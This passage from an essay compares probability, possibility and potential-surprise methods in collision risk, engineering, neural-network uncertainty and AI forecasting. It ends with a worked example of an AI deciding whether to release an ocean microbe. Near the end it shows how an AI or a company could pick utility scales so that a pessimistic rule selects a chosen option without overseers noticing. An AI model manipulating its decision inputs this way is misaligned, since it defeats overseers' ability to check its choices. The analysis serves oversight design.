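Better tracking helps under either approach. If the uncertainty were 20 metres instead of 200, the cautious rule would need only about 64 manoeuvres per collision. Balch and colleagues advise operators who have a few days' warning to collect more data before manoeuvring. Someone who maximises expected utility has the same reason to collect it, provided that she counts the value of what she could learn and doesn't treat a low probability as a reason to stop looking.

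### A reply from confidence distributions

Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Tore Schweder replied to Balch and colleagues in 2020 that a different additive method can avoid false confidence about collisions. They construct a confidence distribution, whose intervals are designed to contain the true value at the stated rate, directly for the distance between the objects. To find the confidence that the true distance is at most 10 metres, they assume it is exactly 10 metres and calculate the probability of an estimate at least as large as the one observed.

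With an estimate of 50 metres and an uncertainty of 200 metres, this confidence is 97 per cent, whereas the usual collision probability is 0.12 per cent. The confidence is high because errors of more than 50 metres are so common that the estimate is only weak evidence against a collision. An operator who read the 97 per cent as the share of such encounters that end in a collision would be badly misled.

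The reply works when the question is whether the distance is above or below a limit, because a confidence distribution for the distance rarely gives high confidence to the wrong answer. But the theorem still applies to other statements, such as one that excludes a narrow range around the true distance. A possibility measure describes the operator's ignorance more clearly, because it assigns a collision a possibility of 0.98 and a necessity of zero.

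The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. As Martin recalls, Schweder and Hjort warned in 2013 that joint confidence distributions, which cover several quantities at once, could easily "lead the statistician astray". Balch and colleagues raise the same objection when an analyst forms a distribution for the object's position and then uses it to calculate a probability for its distance.

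Martin (2026), in *No-prior Bayes reIMagined*, offers a compromise for statisticians who still want a probability distribution. He selects, from the distributions that a valid possibility measure permits, one whose regions contain the true value at exactly the stated rates. This preserves some of the guarantees but can't preserve them all. For a normally distributed measurement, the result is the ordinary Bayesian distribution with a flat prior, so applying it to an object's estimated position would produce probability dilution again.

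### Trusses and dominoes

Engineers compared possibility with probability long before anyone stated the false confidence theorem. *Experimental comparison of probabilistic methods and fuzzy sets for designing under uncertainty* tested the two approaches on a truss (a framework of bars) fixed at one end. Dampers with uncertain properties controlled its vibration, and the truss failed if certain points shook too hard. One computer search chose where to attach extra masses to minimize the probability of failure, and another chose positions to minimize the possibility of failure. The researchers then tested 29 versions of each design in the laboratory, and the probabilistic designs were significantly more reliable.

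The probabilistic search made the biggest reductions in the kinds of failure that were easiest to prevent, while the possibilistic search aimed to make all kinds equally possible. Under the possibilistic rule for "or", the overall possibility of failure falls only if the most possible kind becomes less possible, however easy the others are to prevent.

The experiment's setup favoured probability in two ways. The researchers described the dampers by known probability distributions, and they chose test conditions under which the designs should differ enough for a few trials to show the difference. The result is good evidence that minimising the possibility of failure wastes information when the probabilities are known, but it doesn't show what happens when they are unknown.

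Chen's dissertation, *Comparing Probabilistic and Fuzzy Set Approaches for Designing* (2000), studied that question by varying the amount of information. It compared the methods on a damper problem and on building domino stacks. In both, the design failed only within a small range of the uncertain quantities. Probability gave better designs when there was enough information, but possibility could do better when there was little, and Chen recommended a hybrid of the two methods for that case.

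A distribution fitted to a few measurements can mislead an engineer when the failure zone is narrow. Suppose a damper fails only if its natural frequency falls between 10.0 and 10.2 cycles per second. An engineer measures five dampers, fits a normal curve, and finds a design for which the curve puts almost no probability on that band. If the average of the five measurements is slightly off, the real dampers may fall inside the band. An engineer who minimizes the possibility of failure, rather than its probability, does not distinguish so finely between frequencies and tends to keep the design further from the band.

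Chen designed the problems to expose this weakness, so they show that possibility can do better than probability, but not how often it does. They are also a less direct challenge to a Bayesian who treats the average and spread of the dampers as unknown, because her distribution for the next damper would be wider than the fitted curve and she too would keep further from the band.

### Possibility functions in neural networks

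A neural network that classifies pictures usually gives each class a probability. These probabilities don't show whether the uncertainty comes from an ambiguous picture or from one unlike anything in the training data, and networks often give a high probability to one class even when the input is unfamiliar. A Bayesian solution is to average the predictions from every setting of the network's parameters that fits the training data well. Modern networks have too many parameters for anyone to do this exactly. A common approximation is an ensemble, which trains several networks separately and combines their predictions, but this takes several times as much computation.

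Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, replace the Bayesian posterior with a possibility function. Their method, DAPPr, starts by giving each parameter setting θ the possibility

π(θ) = e^(−L(θ)) / (the largest such value),

where L(θ) is the network's total error on the training data with that setting. The prediction p for a picture then gets the possibility of the best parameter setting that would produce it. This replaces an average over all settings with a search for a maximum.

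The search is still too hard to carry out, so Ni and colleagues make an approximation. They assume that a large network can change its answer for one training picture with almost no effect on the others. The possibility of a prediction for that picture is then proportional to the probability it gives to the correct class. They train a second network to match this target, using a simple formula for its output. For each class k, the network produces a number αₖ, and

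possibility of p = ∏ₖ (pₖ/mₖ)^αₖ,

where mₖ is αₖ divided by the sum of all the α's. The most possible prediction is m, and the sum measures how firmly the network holds to it.

For example, a network might produce α values of 80, 10 and 10 for one picture and 8.8, 1.1 and 1.1 for another. Its best prediction for both is 80, 10 and 10 per cent. But a less confident prediction of 60, 20 and 20 per cent has a possibility of about 0.0001 for the first picture and 0.37 for the second. The network would therefore treat the second picture as much less familiar. Ni and colleagues also add a penalty for large values of α on the wrong classes.

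They compared DAPPr with about a dozen other methods. Many of these used evidential deep learning, in which a network also outputs the amount of evidence for each class. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and a third collection contains photographs of 200 kinds of bird. The networks had to classify these pictures and also detect unfamiliar ones, such as house numbers or scenery. Detection scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

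| Test | DAPPr | Best rival single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 92.0% | 91.9% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10, detecting house numbers | 91.7 | 91.2 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 70.9% | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-100, detecting house numbers | 73.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Birds, accuracy | 56.0% | 51.8% | 52.6% |
| Birds, detecting scenery | 59.4 | 55.7 | 47.2 |

DAPPr's gains on CIFAR-10 are tiny, and the differences in detecting house numbers are smaller than the variation between training runs. On CIFAR-100, DAPPr did worse than its best rival at detecting both kinds of unfamiliar pictures tested. The gains on birds are larger, about four points over the best rival. There DAPPr also beat an ensemble of ten networks on accuracy and on detecting pictures of scenery, but not pictures of textures. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes had far fewer pictures than others,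 its accuracy was about five points above the best rival's.

Ni and colleagues also adapted Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, to answer science questions. DAPPr was 89.5 per cent accurate, against 88.7 per cent for the best rival. It also scored about 1, 2 and 6 points higher at detecting three kinds of unfamiliar question. Its calibration was slightly worse, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 3.1 points against the rival's 2.3. Both gaps were much smaller than the 11.3 points from ordinary training.

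DAPPr is useful because it achieves these results with about as much computation as ordinary training. It is less clear how much possibility theory contributes. Without the penalty on wrong classes, accuracy on birds fell from 56.0 to 49.6 per cent, and the average score for detecting unfamiliar pictures fell from 72 to 54. Ni and colleagues justify the penalty by the principle that a possibility should not exceed what the evidence supports. They also report that it severely reduced the accuracy of an evidential network, so it seems to work only with the rest of their method. But someone could have devised a similar penalty without knowing about possibility theory.

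DAPPr also lacks the guarantee that makes Martin's models attractive. It uses the relative likelihood as its possibility function for the parameters, and Martin warns that a relative likelihood does not control false confidence until a further step calibrates it. The training target applies only to pictures with known labels, so only experiments can show what the network does with an unfamiliar picture. *Possibility-based Inference* (Musavishavazi and Alipour, 2026) proposes another replacement for the posterior, based on a likelihood ratio, but reports no experiments.

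Possibility can also describe the labels that a network learns from. People often disagree about whether one sentence follows from another, and a single correct answer doesn't show their disagreement. In *Probabilistic Classification from Possibilistic Data*, Baaj and Marquis (2026) give each answer a possibility grade instead. They keep only the probability distributions that the grades allow and that rank the answers in the same order as the grades.

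Suppose the grades for three answers are 1, 0.6 and 0.2. If a network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that distribution is in the permitted set, so training doesn't change it. If it gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the first two are in the wrong order, and training moves the probabilities towards the nearest permitted distribution. The trained network still outputs ordinary probabilities. On artificial data, networks trained this way could predict better than networks trained towards a single distribution calculated from the same grades. Baaj and Marquis also report that their method can improve predictions on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs on which human judges disagreed.

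## An AI before a choice it cannot repeat

Suppose an AI system must decide whether to release an engineered microbe into the oceans to digest plastic. It could instead test the microbe in one enclosed lagoon, or wait. Nobody could retrieve the microbe from open water, so the decision is crucial for the whole world. The AI needs a way to grade the possible outcomes, and today's systems have one built in.

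### Probabilities for text

A language model, the kind of neural network behind most current AI systems, learns by predicting text. It reads a passage and gives every possible next word a probability, and these sum to 1. Training penalises it by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. Suppose that one word follows a certain passage 70 per cent of the time. Leaving aside how the model divides the rest, giving that word a probability x costs it on average

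−0.7 log x − 0.3 log(1 − x),

which is smallest at x = 0.7. This is a strictly proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. Additivity is therefore part of the model from the start.

But these are probabilities of words. A model divides probability between "The microbe will die out" and "the strain won't survive", although they mean the same thing. The probability of "yes" after a question also reflects what people tend to write there, which may differ from how often the answer is yes. Later training rewards answers that people like or that complete a task, and a model can earn those rewards without keeping its probabilities accurate.

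Researchers have three main ways to find out how sure a model is: reading the probabilities of the words it wrote, asking it the same thing many times to see whether the answers agree, or asking it to state its confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools. It treats repeated runs as too expensive for long tasks, so it tests word probabilities and stated confidence on simulated customer service for a shop and a telephone company. Given a failed task and a successful one, the measures showed more uncertainty on the failed task between 47 and 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The models were GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, and newer ones may do better.

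An agent's task can fail for reasons outside the model. Oh and colleagues therefore add up the uncertainty of every action and every reply from users and tools, much as Spohn adds ranks along a chain. Most earlier methods count only the uncertainty in the model's own words.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, ran four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and averaging over whole runs hid overconfidence in later steps. They also show that good calibration at each step doesn't guarantee good calibration for the whole task. Suppose an agent is 95 per cent confident at each of ten steps and is right 95 per cent of the time at each. It will complete all ten correctly about 60 per cent of the time if its errors are independent, but 95 per cent of the time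 if they all fall in the same 5 per cent of runs.

### Scoring forecasts of single events

An AI can also search for evidence and forecast events in the world, as people do. Each question in a forecasting tournament concerns something that happens once, but the organisers can score hundreds of answers together. This is a practical reply to Shackle, who asked what a probability for a single event could mean.

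*The knowability of the future* examines about a million resolved contracts from four prediction platforms, over periods from hours to years. Events happened about as often as the traders' probabilities implied, even when the forecast came early. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) adds that forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically too high or too low.

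Human experts can sometimes improve on a market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the prediction market Polymarket with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, whose forecasts Good Judgment sells. On the day before the election, the superforecasters' probabilities for 16 races had an average Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket's had 0.101, where lower is better. These scores assume that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska, but the superforecasters were also ahead if she lost. Someone who gave every candidate 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. The gap could easily be luck, and many Senate races are easy to call, but both sets of probabilities were clearly useful.

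AI systems now forecast as well as the best people, or nearly as well. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working mostly alone, although people forecast better in teams. The institute acknowledges that its comparison with the old forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

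A further problem is that an AI may get its probabilities by copying market prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten the market prices they were shown. An AI that copies a good price still gives its user a good probability, but it can copy only where a market exists, and there may be no market on whether a new microbe will damage the oceans.

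The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a better test, in which ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AI systems and the professionals' answers stay hidden. The ten best systems, as a team, scored 20.03 points below the professionals in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points below in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points by summer. Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant.

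These records are strong evidence against the claim that probability is useless for unique events. In Shackle's terms, a tournament combines many unrepeatable events into a divisible experiment, but the AI with the microbe faces only one such event.

### From tournaments to the open sea

Most tournament questions resolve soon. Typical Metaculus questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a share listing by March. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warns that success on such questions may teach habits that fail over longer periods, such as expecting things to change slowly. Metaculus instructs its own systems to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for questions about Tesla's deliveries but could be terrible for questions about a self-replicating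 microbe.

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found it hard to learn much from past forecasts of ten years or more, partly because they were too vague to judge. In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. So their records so far give little reason to trust one group over the other when they disagree about a distant catastrophe.

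Small probabilities are hard to test. Suppose a forecaster gives 1 per cent to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If all her figures were right, there was still a 5 per cent chance of that result. Distinguishing one in a million from one in a billion would take millions of events.

The AI also needs a conditional forecast of what would happen if it released the microbe. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that, in tests the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Even a correct conditional probability can mislead about cause. A recession might follow a change of government because a weak economy brought the new government to power, not because of anything the government did.

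An AI could separate the two by forecasting many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast but not for a machine. To test such causal forecasts, the institute's researchers use the strategy game *Freeciv*. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows, which they cannot do with the oceans.

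Forecasts have been especially poor about AI, which is changing the conditions of its own development. Alexander reports that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated its progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year. Errors in the same direction every year are not random, although a single low forecast would prove little.

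Before a forecasting tournament begins, someone has already written down the possible answers. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the benchmark contains only yes-or-no questions and that no benchmark measures the work that comes before forecasting. So a forecaster can have an excellent record without ever having had to think of the outcome that mattered.

### Are the futures computable?

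Derbyshire supports his case for potential surprise by citing *Are the Futures Computable?*, a 2025 article by Townsend and colleagues on AI and Knightian uncertainty. On their account, a decision to intervene changes how others behave, and ignoring these reactions makes an unknowable future even harder to deal with. Derbyshire compares the problem to a newspaper contest that the economist John Maynard Keynes described, in which readers win by choosing the face that the average reader will choose, so each reader has to guess the choices of others who are also guessing.

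The microbe could set off reactions of this kind. If people expect it to clear the oceans, manufacturers may make more plastic, or add chemicals that the microbe can't digest. A rival state may release a cruder strain. An AI could know exactly how these people behaved before the microbe existed and still be wrong about what they would do afterwards.

However, people already forecast decisions that depend on one another. Derbyshire gives central banks as a prime example of recursion, because financial firms keep adapting to each new rule. Yet according to Good Judgment, its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, they put its probability at 100 per cent, while the market's estimate stayed in the low 90s. This evidence is limited, because the superforecasters were forecasting the bank's decision, not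 its effects on the economy.

A forecast can also be accurate when people react to it. Suppose an AI publishes a probability x that manufacturers will make more plastic. The higher x is, the more regulators do to prevent the increase, so the true probability becomes 0.6 − 0.5x. A forecast of 0.4 is then correct, since 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Economists showed in the 1950s that a self-consistent forecast like this exists whenever the reaction changes smoothly with the forecast. But the forecaster must know roughly what the reaction will be, and Townsend and colleagues doubt that forecasters can know this.

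Not all of Derbyshire's examples support that doubt. He suggests that when the United States and Israel intervened in Iran in 2026, they may have failed to consider that Iran could close the Strait of Hormuz. But analysts had discussed that response for decades, and overlooking a known possibility is the kind of mistake a careful AI would be good at preventing.

Which side is right therefore depends on whether anyone can list the reactions in advance. If someone can, an AI that explores a thousand combinations should do better than a committee, but otherwise more computing power mostly adds detail to an incomplete list. This limits AI forecasting, but it isn't a reason to prefer potential surprise to probability, because an AI can't assign a degree of surprise or a probability to a reaction it hasn't identified.

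### Release, pilot or wait

Suppose the AI lists three possibilities: the microbe is benign, disruptive (it also eats fishing nets) or catastrophic (it poisons marine life). The numbers for the three options measure how good each result would be.

| | Benign | Disruptive | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Probability | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Release | 100 | 20 | −1,000 |
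| Pilot | 60 | 30 | −200 |
| Wait | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The choice depends on the representation and the rule that goes with it:

| Rule | Release | Pilot | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.8 | 54.7 | 10 | release |
| Lowest expected value | −34 | 25 | 10 | pilot |
| Pessimistic value | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | release or pilot |
| Optimistic value | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | release |
| Focus gain minus focus loss | 0 | 40 | 10 | pilot |
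| Utilities for ranks | 2 | 1 | 1 | release |

With precise probabilities, releasing the microbe is worth

0.9 × 100 + 0.09 × 20 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = 81.8.

This result depends on the 1 per cent probability of catastrophe. If the AI raises that probability and keeps the other two in the ratio of 10 to 1, the pilot becomes the better choice at about 4.2 per cent, and waiting becomes better at about 18 per cent.

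To find the lowest expected value, the AI treats its possibilities as upper limits on probability. The worst distribution they allow gives the three states probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Releasing the microbe is then worth 60 + 6 − 100 = −34, and the pilot is worth 36 + 9 − 20 = 25. So these two rules differ mainly in whether the AI gives a catastrophe a 1 or 10 per cent chance.

The pessimistic rule needs utilities between 0 and 1. Let the results of releasing have utilities of 1, 0.55 and 0, those of the pilot 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and waiting 0.5. Then

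release = min{max(0, 1), max(0.6, 0.55), max(0.9, 0)} = 0.6,

pilot = min{max(0, 0.8), max(0.6, 0.6), max(0.9, 0.2)} = 0.6.

The catastrophe affects neither value, and would do so only if its possibility rose above 0.4. The refined rule that compares the remaining numbers breaks the tie in favour of the pilot, but only because a disruptive microbe would do less harm in a lagoon (0.6 against 0.55). An overseer who saw the AI choose the pilot might wrongly conclude that it had taken the catastrophe into account.

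To apply Shackle's rule, suppose that surprise, on a scale from 0 to 10, is 0 for benign, 6 for disruptive and 9 for catastrophic. Suppose also that the neutral outcome has a value of 0 and that the AI wants one unit of gain for each unit of loss. With the simple formula for ascendancy, the catastrophe is the focus loss of a release. It is equivalent to an unsurprising loss of 100, which cancels the focus gain. But Shackle's conditions allow other formulas, and three of them each lead to a different choice.

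| Formula for ascendancy | Release | Pilot | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| size × (1 − y/10)³ | 99 | 59.8 | 10 | release |
| size × (1 − y/10) | 0 | 40 | 10 | pilot |
| size² × (1 − y/10) | −216 | −3 | 10 | wait |

Ranks of 0, 1 and 2 match the three probabilities if each rank stands for a factor of ten. To use Giang and Shenoy's utilities, the AI compares each result with a gamble between 100 and −1,000. Every result from −200 to 60 is as good as a gamble with a 4 to 27 per cent chance of the worst outcome. On a scale of tenfold steps, these chances all round to one in ten, so the results all get a value of 1. The release comes out best, as it does under expected utility, but the pilot ties with waiting even though the pilot's expected utility is more than five times as high.

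All these figures leave out what the AI could learn from a pilot. Suppose it could release the microbe everywhere after a successful trial, and this would raise the utility of the pilot's benign result from 60 to 91, a little below 100 because of the delay. The pilot's expected utility would then be 81.9 + 2.7 − 2 = 82.6, slightly higher than that of releasing at once. So an AI with precise probabilities can prefer the reversible step even if it thinks a catastrophe has only a 1 per cent chance, as long as it considers its later choices.

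### An outcome missing from the list

Now suppose the AI adds "something else". It guesses that this would be worth −500 after a release, −100 after a pilot and 10 if it waits.

With precise probabilities, the AI has to assign some probability to the new entry and scale down the other three. At 5 per cent, releasing is worth 52.7 and the pilot 47. At 10 per cent, releasing is worth 23.6 and the pilot 39.2. The pilot is better above about 6.3 per cent, so the choice depends on a probability for which the AI has little evidence.

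If the AI instead gives "something else" a possibility of 1, as Shackle's residual hypothesis suggests, it can assume that the unforeseen will certainly happen. The lowest expected values then fall to −550 for a release and −110 for the pilot, so the AI waits. It also waits under the pessimistic rule. Shackle left the residual out of the comparison, so his chooser would still pick the pilot. If she included it at −500 and −100, she would wait too.

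Waiting is the best option here only because the AI assumed that it was safe. If a rival might release a cruder strain in the meantime, so that an unforeseen event could also cause a loss of 150 after waiting, the lowest expected value of waiting is −150 and the pilot is best again. An AI that treats inaction as the neutral point can therefore be reckless without noticing. But if it assigned a possibility of 1 to unforeseen events in every decision, it would refuse many useful actions only because it could imagine something going wrong.

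An AI can get some evidence about the size of the reserve. It could list the likely results of hundreds of past technologies, using only what people knew at the time, and count how often the list missed the most important result. The test is hard to run fairly because the AI's training text usually describes what happened next. A model trained only on older text would avoid that problem, but it would still be tested only on technologies that people survived.

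### Data, stakes and scales

Probability has a large advantage where there are many similar cases. Training already rewards it, and overseers can score it. Ranks and potential surprise are poorly suited to statistics. Possibility measures do better, and Martin and colleagues point out that conformal prediction, a widely used machine learning method, is a special case of their approach.

Suppose the AI has forecast how far an organism would spread in each of 99 earlier trials. For the new trial, a spread of 50 kilometres would mean a larger error than in all but four of them. Conformal prediction gives that distance a possibility of

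(4 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.05.

The true distance will get a possibility of 0.05 or less at most 5 per cent of the time, which also protects the AI from false confidence. But this guarantee holds only if the new trial could just as well have been any of the old ones, and a first release into the open sea does not meet that condition. With 99 earlier trials, no distance can have a possibility below 0.01, so the AI can't use this method to show that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

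Expected utility responds most to the size of a disaster. Suppose the catastrophe would cause a loss of N after a release and a fifth as much after a pilot. If its probability is 1 per cent, releasing is best when N is below about 4,400, the pilot is best from there to about 23,000, and waiting is best above that. The pessimistic rule doesn't distinguish these cases, because the worst outcome already has a utility of 0.

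The same responsiveness causes trouble when the probability is tiny and the possible loss is huge. If N is a billion, a chance of one in a million subtracts 1,000 from the value of a release, while a chance of one in a billion subtracts only 1. The AI should wait at the higher probability and release at the lower one, but no forecasting record could show which is right. Upper limits on probability don't solve this, because the AI would still need evidence that the limit was one in a billion rather than one in a million.

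In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that decision makers need to know not only how likely an outcome is but also why, and what would change its chances. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and expects AI to be good at supplying these explanations, but also finds that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident. A stated probability at least lets overseers compare the AI with other forecasters. Possibilities show more clearly what the AI doesn't know, but an AI that gives every outcome a possibility of 1 can never be proved wrong.

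An overseer also can't use Martin and colleagues' method to confirm that the microbe is safe. They hold that data can refute a hypothesis but never confirm it, so they give necessity no weight by itself. The overseer would learn only how far the data fail to rule out harm.

An AI, or a company that set it up, could make the pessimistic rule select a particular option by choosing a convenient scale for the utilities. The four sets of utilities below rank the seven results in the same order, and the possibilities are the same in each.

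| 100 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 10 | −200 | −1,000 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | release or pilot |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | release |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | pilot |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0 | wait |

An overseer could test these numbers against gambles, as with the mechanic's utilities, but few overseers would notice that changing 0.8 to 0.58 had ruled out the pilot.

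Expected utility is harder to manipulate in this way, since doubling every payoff or adding 100 to each does not change the choice. A manipulator has to alter the probabilities or the relative sizes of the payoffs. Raising the chance of catastrophe from 1 to 5 per cent would be enough to change it, and would be just as hard to detect if nobody else had made a forecast. If the AI compares options by their lowest expected values, the manipulator could alter the upper limit on the chance of catastrophe. The AI releases the microbe if that limit is below about 2.5 per cent, waits if it is above about 16.5 per cent, and otherwise runs the pilot. Shackle's theory is the easiest to abuse, because someone can change the ascendancy formula without changing any judgement about the microbe.

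### Hybrid designs

Since each representation does some things badly, a designer might combine them. Martin and colleagues' method already combines possibilities with averaging. It would pick the pilot here if its limits on probability were sound.

A designer could also have the AI reject any option whose lowest expected value is negative, then choose the remaining option with the highest expected utility. This rule excludes the release (−34) and leaves the pilot (54.7) ahead of waiting (10). It keeps the AI from waiting merely because an option has a bad worst case, but the AI's choice can change abruptly when a lowest expected value crosses zero. If the upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe were 6 per cent instead of 10, the lowest expected value of a release would be about 7, and the AI would release the microbe.

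A smoother design mixes the two values according to how far the AI trusts its probabilities. With a weight w on expected utility,

release = 81.8w − 34(1 − w),

pilot = 54.7w + 25(1 − w).

The release scores higher than the pilot only if w is above about 0.69. An AI could set w from its record on similar questions, relying on its probabilities for familiar kinds of trial and being more cautious about new ones. In this example, the same distribution is the worst for both options, so the mixture is equivalent to expected utility with a higher probability of catastrophe, which is about 3.8 per cent when the options tie. The designer has replaced a judgement about the microbe with one about the AI, which may be easier to check but has the same effect on the choice.

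In both designs, the AI must also plan ahead when it makes several choices. Otherwise, it could turn down a sure gain, as in Elga's two bets.

The AI could also combine the rules by acting when they agree and asking its overseers when they don't. Here it would report that a release is best if the chance of catastrophe is near 1 per cent, that a pilot is best if the chance is near 10 per cent, and that either answer could change if the list is incomplete. The overseers would then know which question to investigate, and could order more laboratory tests before choosing.

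This works only if the AI doesn't ask too often, because people who receive hundreds of warnings a day stop reading them. Lin and colleagues suggest considering how much an intervention would change the outcome as well as how likely the plan is to fail. An agent that is unsure about a spelling can go ahead, since someone can correct it later. For the microbe, choosing a pilot instead of a release would reduce the damage from a catastrophe by 800, and a mistaken release couldn't be corrected later.
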